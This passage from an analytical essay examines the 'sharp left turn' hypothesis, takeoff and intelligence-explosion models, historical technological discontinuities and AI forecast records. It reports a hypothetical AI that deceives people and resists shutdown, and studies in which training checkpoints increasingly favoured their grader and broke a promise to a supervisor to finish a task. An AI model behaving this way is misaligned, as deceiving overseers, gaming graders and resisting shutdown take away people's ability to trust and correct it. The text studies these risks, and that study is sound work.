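The capability indexes discussed so far measure what models can do, whereas the sharp left turn is a hypothesis about whether models will still do what people want once they can do far more. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects that some team's AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained specifically for the tasks it does best. It would then be able to threaten the world more or less by itself. He predicts that the training that had kept it aligned with its developers' aims will fail at the same time.

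Soares illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in games and simulations to pursue goals stated in English, let certain characters switch them off, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its skills carry over to the outside world, but its willingness to be shut down does not, and it starts deceiving people when that is useful.

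Soares argues that skills and goals generalize for different reasons. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because mistaken beliefs cause failures almost everywhere. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards those of its developers. An AI with almost any goal will also achieve more of it by staying switched on, so greater skill works against the habit of accepting shutdown. He does not assume that the AI redesigns itself, since humans overtook chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains.

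### Four claims in one

Other alignment researchers soon split the hypothesis into claims that could be true or false separately. For each one, some observations would count against it beforehand, while others could come only from the event itself:

| Claim | Evidence against it beforehand | What only the event can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities spread to many fields without training in them | New skills keep appearing only where developers train for them | Whether a much stronger AI masters an untrained field |
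| They spread abruptly | Scores in untrained fields rise steadily over several generations of models | Whether the last step to dangerous ability is a jump |
| Earlier alignment methods then fail | The same methods keep working through large gains in ability | Whether they work on an AI that could defeat its developers |
| People cannot intervene in time | In rehearsals, developers find and fix hidden failures quickly | Whether they manage it under real pressure |

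Each observation in the middle column would be useful but not decisive evidence, and some have already been made. The acceleration since 2024 is clearest in mathematics and programming, which developers deliberately trained for, and this is mild evidence against the first claim.

The hypothesis does not depend on the change being abrupt. If an AI's abilities took two years to spread, people might watch it happen and still fail to find new alignment methods in time. Evidence of smooth progress would therefore refute the "sharp" part but leave much of the danger. A jump in ability, such as grokking, does not show that alignment will fail.

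One proposed cause of an abrupt change is a bottleneck. Suppose a project requires an AI to plan, program and understand its own situation, and the AI succeeds at each of the first two 90 per cent of the time but at the third only 5 per cent. If the three are independent, it completes about 4 per cent of projects. Improving the weak skill to 90 per cent raises the completion rate to about 73 per cent. Someone who tested the skills separately could see which one was holding the AI back, so under this version of the claim there could be warning of the change.

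### The argument from human evolution

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who spread their genes, and it gave them drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that served this end. Their descendants learned to reason about almost anything, including how to build rockets, although selection had never favoured that skill. But people who understand genetics still eat and have sex for reasons other than spreading their genes, and many use condoms. If training shapes an AI as selection shaped us, we should expect its skills to generalize but not its good behaviour.

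Few people dispute the account of our drives. It is harder to show that the change was sharp, because its date depends on the measure. Soares says that humans put a sharp kink in the record of what animals can do, and mentions airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and human airspeed was zero until the first balloons in 1783, so those kinks belong to the industrial age. Measuring stone tools or population would give the break a different date, and each date suggests a different cause, such as better brains, culture, farming or science.

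Whether our "alignment" failed also depends on the measure. Selection succeeded very well if we count the people alive, but failed if we look at what those people are trying to do. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, describes an argument by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace that evolution did fairly well, since people still want children and the species has survived. On the other side, nobody offers their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, and most countries have birth rates well below replacement.

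The step from humans to AI has drawn the strongest objection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans took off for a reason that does not apply to AI. What an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it, and only its genes carry over. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than selection could change genes. On this account, humans took off because culture removed this bottleneck, not because their brains suddenly improved.

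AI developers have no bottleneck of that size to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training and discarding millions of small ones. They do train each new model from scratch, but if each uses ten times as much compute as the last, recovering all the compute used on earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's total. To repeat what evolution did, Pope says, developers would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one about a billion times more optimization power, leave human values out of its objective and let it run unsupervised.

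Pope also rejects the condom example. A modern person has a new brain that has learned in the modern environment since birth, not an ancient brain moved into it. So the contrast between ancient and modern behaviour does not show how a single trained system behaves when its circumstances change.

I think this greatly weakens the analogy, but "no evidence" goes too far. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi, cited earlier) replies that understanding one development does not make the whole of evolution irrelevant, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope's explanation may also be incomplete, because farming societies made a second leap long after culture began, as a commenter on his post pointed out. Still, one species is an even smaller basis for a general theory than the extreme elections that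 Mayhew objected to.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons, but he thinks Pope considers only part of what made humans powerful. Progress requires people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data and nobody to correct them. When he wrote, Byrnes thought public AI models could not learn this way to any significant degree, because they had no way to make their own corrections permanent. For him, the sharp left turn is the change from AI that cannot learn this way to AI that can.

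He imagines a demigod, Ev, in place of evolution. Ev designs the human brain and its drives 100,000 years ago, tests people in Africa and leaves. She returns to find ice cream, video games and contraception. People still have the brains she designed, but they have given themselves choices she never considered. Pope's objection about one learning process inside another does not apply to Ev, because she designs people directly, as programmers would design an AI.

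The story depends heavily on Ev's absence, whereas developers can watch an AI continuously and examine its internal activity. Byrnes raises this objection himself, but doubts that people will keep up once AI is learning by itself. He also allows that Ev might be pleased with what she finds, so his analogy supports a prediction of surprise better than one of disaster.

His opponents argue that alignment should generalize further than ability, because wanting something is easier than knowing how to do it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one, and an AI could likewise learn people's preferences about things that nobody can yet do. The central disagreement is whether such a preference would last as the AI changed its own ideas and options. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, without much confidence.

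### Evidence that does not count yet

Soares expected readers to ask whether his view was unfalsifiable. He answered that a model's success on moral questions is "not much evidence either way", and that models will do better on various alignment measures before the turn while the real difficulty remains. He admitted that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. A commenter argued to Byrnes that language models understand people well and improve gradually enough for developers to correct mistakes. Byrnes gave a similar reply, that today's models cannot settle the question because the turn has not happened yet.

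In the post that set out his hypothesis, Soares also said which evidence he would set aside, whereas the similar excuse that a realignment's effects were "not yet apparent" came after a failed prediction. He never gave a deadline, so he has not missed one, and the turn can never be overdue.

The hypothesis has become less strict about timing. Soares wrote that alignment would fail "in the same stroke" as capabilities leapt forward. Byrnes would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run", lasting perhaps a couple of years. He may well be right, but he is making a different claim, much as Campbell did with his staggered realignment.

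Byrnes's definition is easier to test. Researchers could leave an AI system alone for a month, like the mathematicians, with no new data and no changes by its developers. They would choose a subject in which no program can check the answers, and experts would compare the system's work from before and after the month without knowing which was which. Byrnes had already explained that formal mathematics is a special case because a proof checker can do the selecting. AI's 2026 proofs of famous conjectures with the help of such checkers are therefore weak evidence that the turn has begun.

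Soares named some things that might change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and superintelligence without a turn would refute it, though too late to be of use. He could also imagine AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he could say only that he hoped to recognize those thresholds on sight. Burnham's build-up of tension had the same weakness. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later defence, says that readers overlook the specific dynamics by which alignment is supposed to break. If those dynamics are specific, defenders should be able to say which one researchers would see first.

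Discounting good behaviour is reasonable only to the extent that both sides predict it. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a current model has a 90 per cent chance of passing some alignment test if the hypothesis is true and a 95 per cent chance if it is false. A pass lowers the probability of the hypothesis only slightly, to about 49 per cent. But a failure would raise it to about 67 per cent, and passes on ten independent tests would lower it to about 37 per cent. Anyone who gives passes no weight must also give failures no weight.

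Some evidence suggests that test scores are a poor guide to later behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared models' scores on seven safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour they learned in later reinforcement learning. Most of the benchmarks did not predict that behaviour. The best predictor was a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinions. Safer scores on it correlated with less harmful behaviour in two training environments (−0.87 and −0.57), but there was no significant relationship in a third. These results support Soares's distrust of good scores. They also show that researchers can study the problem in current models, without waiting for a sharp left turn.

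The best reply to the charge of untestability is that a danger can be real even if it gives no warning. A geological fault, for example, can slip without any foreshocks. So the lack of an early test is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. Seismologists worry about quiet faults because they have records of other earthquakes and can measure strain in the ground, whereas supporters of the sharp left turn have one disputed case and an argument about incentives. How likely we think the turn is should depend mainly on how strong that case and that argument are. Political scientists could safely wait for the next election, but it isn't safe to wait and see whether the turn happens, so even a fairly low probability could justify precautions.

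### Traits that change during training

Researchers can already check whether traits related to alignment change suddenly as models train. The most relevant study is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The study looked for reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically, just as OpenMind's systems seemed fine before the turn.

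To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's, the preferences are swapped. If each copy writes in the style its own grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

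They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while results on conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The rise was nearly steady on two of the four main sets and weaker and less consistent on the other two.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87 per cent and 9 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap grew roughly fivefold, from 16 percentage points to 78. It grew by a similar factor in log-odds,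 so the result does not depend on the choice of scale.

These changes look gradual, but the evidence is thin. Four checkpoints cannot distinguish a steady climb from a jump between two of them, and the honesty test used only an early and a late one. The finding also may not apply to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo had too little of that training. Anyone who gives this explanation should say how much would have been enough, because otherwise it could explain away any failed replication.

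Other companies' models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, and that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Because the methods differ, these findings do not establish a trend from one generation of models to the next.

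*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests how such a trait could spread. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to the trait's correlation with success. In a small simulated learner, traits that were not part of the reward became more common if they were correlated with rewarded behaviour, and rarer if the correlation was negative. The equation tracked these changes very well, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the equation is close to an accounting identity and needs up-to-date correlations at every step.

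Selection of this kind can look sudden even when it is steady. Suppose that attempts showing a trait succeed 60 per cent of the time and other attempts 50 per cent, and that each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate. The odds of seeing the trait then rise by a fifth every round, so the log-odds rise in a straight line. A trait that starts in one attempt in 10,000 takes about 25 rounds to reach 1 per cent, another 25 to reach half of all attempts, and 25 more to reach 99 per cent. Someone who read a few dozen answers at a time would probably notice nothing for the first 25 rounds, then see the trait spread to almost all of them over the next 50.

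*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. If 1,000 rounds of training cover 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 rounds of practice. With 100 kinds, it gets about 10. Reward-seeking can get practice in all 1,000 rounds either way.

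In that model, a boundary separates conditions where reward-seeking wins from conditions where it loses. A developer could cross this boundary by training a new AI system on more varied tasks than the last one. The new system would end up seeking reward although the old one had not, even if neither changed abruptly during its own training.

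## Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. The usual argument that it will be fast goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, an essay on AI research, credits Good with the first theory of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to a system helps it make the next. According to the essay, every major AI laboratory is now working towards recursive self-improvement.

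### What "fast" has meant

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might redesign itself and leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or less. Hanson expected many firms to improve AI together by trading with one another, so that no project got far ahead. He too expected fast growth, and thought the whole economy might eventually double every few months or even weeks. They disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen within one project or across the economy.

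In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Two people could therefore agree about every event and still disagree about the speed because they date the takeoff's start differently.

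The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids this problem. In a slow takeoff, world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be about six times as fast as normal growth. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, at about 30 per cent.

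If output grew steadily by 19 per cent a year from January 2027, the four-year doubling would be complete at the end of 2030. It could be complete by the end of 2028 if growth were 3 per cent a year in 2025 and 2026 and 38 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028, because the four years can include years of ordinary growth. If output doubled during 2027 alone, that would settle the question the other way by early 2028. If growth stays near 3 per cent, the question will never be settled by this test.

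Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast depends on how quickly AI's output grows. A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its output triples every year. The economy first doubles in one year when AI goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. In the four years before that, AI's output rose from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent. If human output also grew by 3 per cent a year, total output more than doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's output instead grew fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced a third as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about 50 per cent over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast, even though growth is continuous in both cases.

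World output could also respond late, because a laboratory might have an AI far beyond human level before many businesses had used it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to reach human level soon but to take a long time to transform the physical world. She suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work.

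### When research speeds up research

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chip factories. Improving software could be the fastest of these because it needs no new factories.

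Whether that loop accelerates depends mainly on one number, *r*. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, and that a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever the software becomes twice as efficient. Each doubling of all the research done so far then produces *r* doublings of efficiency. If *r* is above 1, efficiency outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling comes sooner than the last:

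| *r* | Time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About a sixth of the original |
| 1 | The same | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 times the original |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 32 times the original |

If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the formula reaches infinity in less than two years. Software can't improve without limit, so the model also needs an estimate of how far it can improve.

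Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) sets ranges for *r*, for the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and for the distance to the limit, then simulates many combinations of them. It assumes that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and treats equal proportional steps in that range as equally likely. *r* therefore has a 58 per cent chance of being above 1, so acceleration is only somewhat more likely than not on these assumptions. The paper concludes that a software explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, but probably not more than ten.

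Forethought estimates that the limit is 6 to 16 powers of ten away, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. The estimate is based partly on people's guesses. A co-author, commenting on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, calls the figures "especially speculative" and accepts that the range may be too narrow. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

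The main objection is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic had cited this as a reason why progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, without adding chips, raises research output by only 41 per cent (a factor of the square root of 2). Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, and on Forethought's range the chance of that is about 27 per cent. That figure may be too low, because the range may already allow for some of the effect, and because better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. But nobody has tested how well a very large number of AI researchers could manage with a fixed supply of chips, and whether there is an explosion could easily depend on this.

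The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a more detailed simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and how long superintelligence will take after that. In August 2026 the group added the time needed for training runs, since a better training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

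The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8. The METR model's median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. It leaves out the fully automated coding and superhuman research judgment behind the AI Futures Model's fastest timelines, so it is some evidence that a rapid takeoff doesn't depend on them. But both models assume that automating research speeds up progress, so the METR model is not independent evidence that this feedback exists.

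The basic feedback model has no discontinuity, and neither does the workshop that doubled its output every year. Yet if we fitted one straight line to accelerating growth before a given date and another after it, the slope would change sharply at almost any date we chose.

### Past technologies as a base rate

How often other technologies have changed abruptly can help us judge whether to expect an abrupt change in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to measure this. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at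 least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 39 large jumps, but judged only 14 of them robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends (32 per cent). Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message.

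The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32 per cent is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) describes the cases as "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. An estimate of how often elections realign the parties would have the same problem if it were based only on the canonical calendar. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective list of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer study, as its author assumes, the rate would be 8 per cent. A commenter who explains how AI Impacts selected its cases thinks even this may be too high.

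The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, says that explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, before the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. If strength had been growing by equal amounts, nuclear weapons came about 3 million years ahead of trend. If it had been doubling every 500 years, they came about 5,600 years ahead. The jump is enormous either way, but smaller ones can disappear when the curve changes. Royal Navy warships show 17 jumps of 10 to 100 years across two measures of size if the trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply.

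Whether a trend shows a jump also depends on what is measured. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the 6 that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Six is a small sample, but the difference suggests that we should expect more jumps on narrow AI benchmarks than in AI's overall usefulness.

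Key required a realignment to be durable, but AI Impacts does not require its jumps to last. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month, and it took eight years to get another one working. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

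AI Impacts found no jump in the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Many people remember the neural network AlexNet's win in a 2012 image-recognition contest as a breakthrough. AI Impacts found no such jump there either, although it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

These base rates are more useful for judging claims of a sudden jump in level than for judging an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about acceleration. AI Impacts noticed several large changes in the rate of progress. From 1956, for example, the airspeed record rose by 129 miles an hour each year, up from 16. But AI Impacts did not count such changes systematically, so its study doesn't show how often a technology's rate of progress increases eightfold.

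### Curves that name a date

Some forecasters fit a hyperbola to past growth and read off the date at which it reaches infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did this with estimates of world population going back about two thousand years, and their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade of the forecast. The date has now passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. The hyperbola that fits the size of the Royal Navy's ships reaches infinity in the late 1860s.

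Such dates are sensitive to the latest measurements. In the simplest hyperbola, one divided by the quantity falls in a straight line, and the explosion comes when that line reaches zero. If a quantity was 10 in 2020 and 20 in 2025, the predicted date is 2030. If the 2025 figure should have been 18, the date moves to early 2031, and if it should have been 16, to 2033. Most AI measures are at least that uncertain.

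*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking post from early 2026, shows how much a predicted date can depend on a single series. It fitted hyperbolas to five measures, including exam scores and the price of running a model, and got a date in 2034, precise to the millisecond. But only the number of research papers about emergence curved towards any date, and the post points out that this shows people's interest in AI accelerating. The best hyperbola for each of the other measures was nearly a straight line. Without the papers, the date moved to the edge of whatever range was searched. When a reader found mistakes in three exam scores, correcting them did not change the date, because exam scores had never influenced it.

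A more serious proposal comes from *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*. It borrows a formula that the physicist Didier Sornette uses to predict the end of financial bubbles, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date while oscillating faster and faster. The formula fails if the date passes without a change. It can also fail earlier, if the acceleration has the wrong shape or the oscillations do not appear. The author objects that METR has not specified a result that would make it abandon its time-horizon trend. The objection is fair, but the alternative has seven parameters, and the author admits that METR's series is too short to estimate them. The author has not fitted the formula, but promises to drop the hypothesis for time horizons if a competent analyst fits it within a year and the result goes against it.

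### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Companies must turn a new AI method into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must change. Each step has its own speed limit. They argue that self-improving AI would not remove these limits, because most of them are outside the technology.

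The essay says it tries to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their thesis as "almost tautological" to many readers. They say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it and, consistently, that a disappointing model should not make anyone more confident in it. If the thesis is only that AI affects society when people use it, it is true but no future event could refute it. The claim that AI's effects will take decades is a real prediction, but it will take a long time to test.

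Two of their predictions are more specific. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment could test either prediction. However, they allow the human competitors to use simple automated tools, and they regard mastery of tools, including AI, as part of human ability. If the tools improve along with the AI, the human side might never lose, so experimenters would have to specify the tools in advance.

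Forecasters of a rapid takeoff asked skeptics what the world would look like in 2027, and the skeptics answered that it would look much like 2025. A takeoff in 2027 would refute this prediction. The skeptics concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their opponents at the AI Futures Project expect a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years, so they will have been wrong if there is none by 2035.

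In September 2026 Narayanan went further and predicted that there would be no discontinuity even if AI automated every task in most cognitive jobs, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. This prediction could become unfalsifiable if any work that people still do counts as essential. But it would clearly be wrong if a laboratory stopped using human researchers and progress then sped up greatly.

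The American economy still looked normal in May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. That fits their view, but it is weak evidence against a takeoff that begins inside laboratories, because people who predict one would not expect it to affect the national accounts much yet.

### How the forecasts have done

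The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it makes many numerical predictions. It depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That main prediction can't be checked yet, but the predictions for 2025 can. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as their group predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July as more data came in. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

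The individual predictions varied considerably in accuracy. In the scenario, scores on a coding benchmark rose from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The published curve is the fairer standard because it was the only one readers had.

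The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58 and 66 per cent when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 when they counted every prediction separately. They published both results and explained why they preferred the lower, less flattering one.

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. It did not, and he noted that several much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps. Judging by 2025 alone, people who expected an abrupt change were too hasty.

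In 2026 the errors went the other way, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters kept revising their dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought theirs forward mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published full ranges, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, switched to a more demanding milestone, an AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI:

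| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the group's earlier model |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027, according to all the forecasters |

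Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, and this group explains each revision. But the revisions make it harder to say which forecast we should hold them to. The ranges also matter more than the medians. In August, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that full coding automation would come before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would come after October 2070.

METR's October report on Anthropic prompted the latest revision. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2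 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They said that the model had been wrong and began looking for the reason.

Their new forecast depends heavily on this one estimate. Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the main model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives February 2027. Most of these methods use data about Anthropic, so they are not independent. If part of the recent pace came from the one-time jump at Mythos Preview, extending that pace in a straight line makes the dates too early.

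Estimates of how much AI helps with research also vary widely. In surveys, Anthropic's staff said that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, 4 times as fast. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2. He assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, which puts full automation in May 2028. Under the same assumptions, starting from the staff's 4 gives September 2027, and starting from METR's 1.04 gives spring 2030.

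Sceptics' predictions have had mixed results too. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Their claim looks too confident if METR is right that AI now accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, though people still direct the research. Narayanan has a better record on software. He recalls that a year earlier many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have reached that point, but he reports that they release software only moderately faster and still need their engineers.

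Others have moved sharply towards expecting a rapid takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. By contrast, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites a September essay in which the technologist Ramez Naam argued that no explosion was imminent.

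The two camps read the same chart differently. Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI does at each of several levels of autonomy. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan points out that the highest level, at which AI seems to complete tasks with full autonomy, is still at zero, and he expects no sudden change even if it reaches 100 per cent. The 2027 forecast could therefore come true without refuting him, but a large acceleration afterwards would refute him.

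## How to state a discontinuity claim so that it can fail

Two forecasters can agree about every measurement of AI in 2027 and still disagree about whether a discontinuity occurred, unless they settle beforehand what would count as one. No political scientist proposed the seven requirements below as a set, but each answers a problem that came up with elections or with AI:

| State in advance | Reason | Case |
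|---|---|---|
| The measure | A change can look abrupt on one measure and not on another | The 1896 election shifted the House but had little lasting effect on the pattern among states |
| The kind of discontinuity | A level jump and a slope change look alike at first | Claude Mythos Preview produced slope ratios of up to 4.3, but the steeper slope did not last |
| Its minimum size | When changes come in all sizes, anyone can call a middling one a break | Mayhew found large, medium and small electoral changes, not two types |
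| The window of dates | A claim without a deadline can never be late | Soares gave no date for the sharp left turn |
| How long it must last | A surge can look like a lasting jump | New Hampshire swung to the Democrats in 1932 and soon swung back |
| The rival model it must beat | A line with a bend always fits old data at least as well as a straight one | Several smooth curves predicted AI progress nearly as well as separate lines for reasoning models |
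| The result that would refute it | Without one, supporters can reinterpret a failure | When no realignment arrived in the 1960s, scholars proposed new kinds of realignment |

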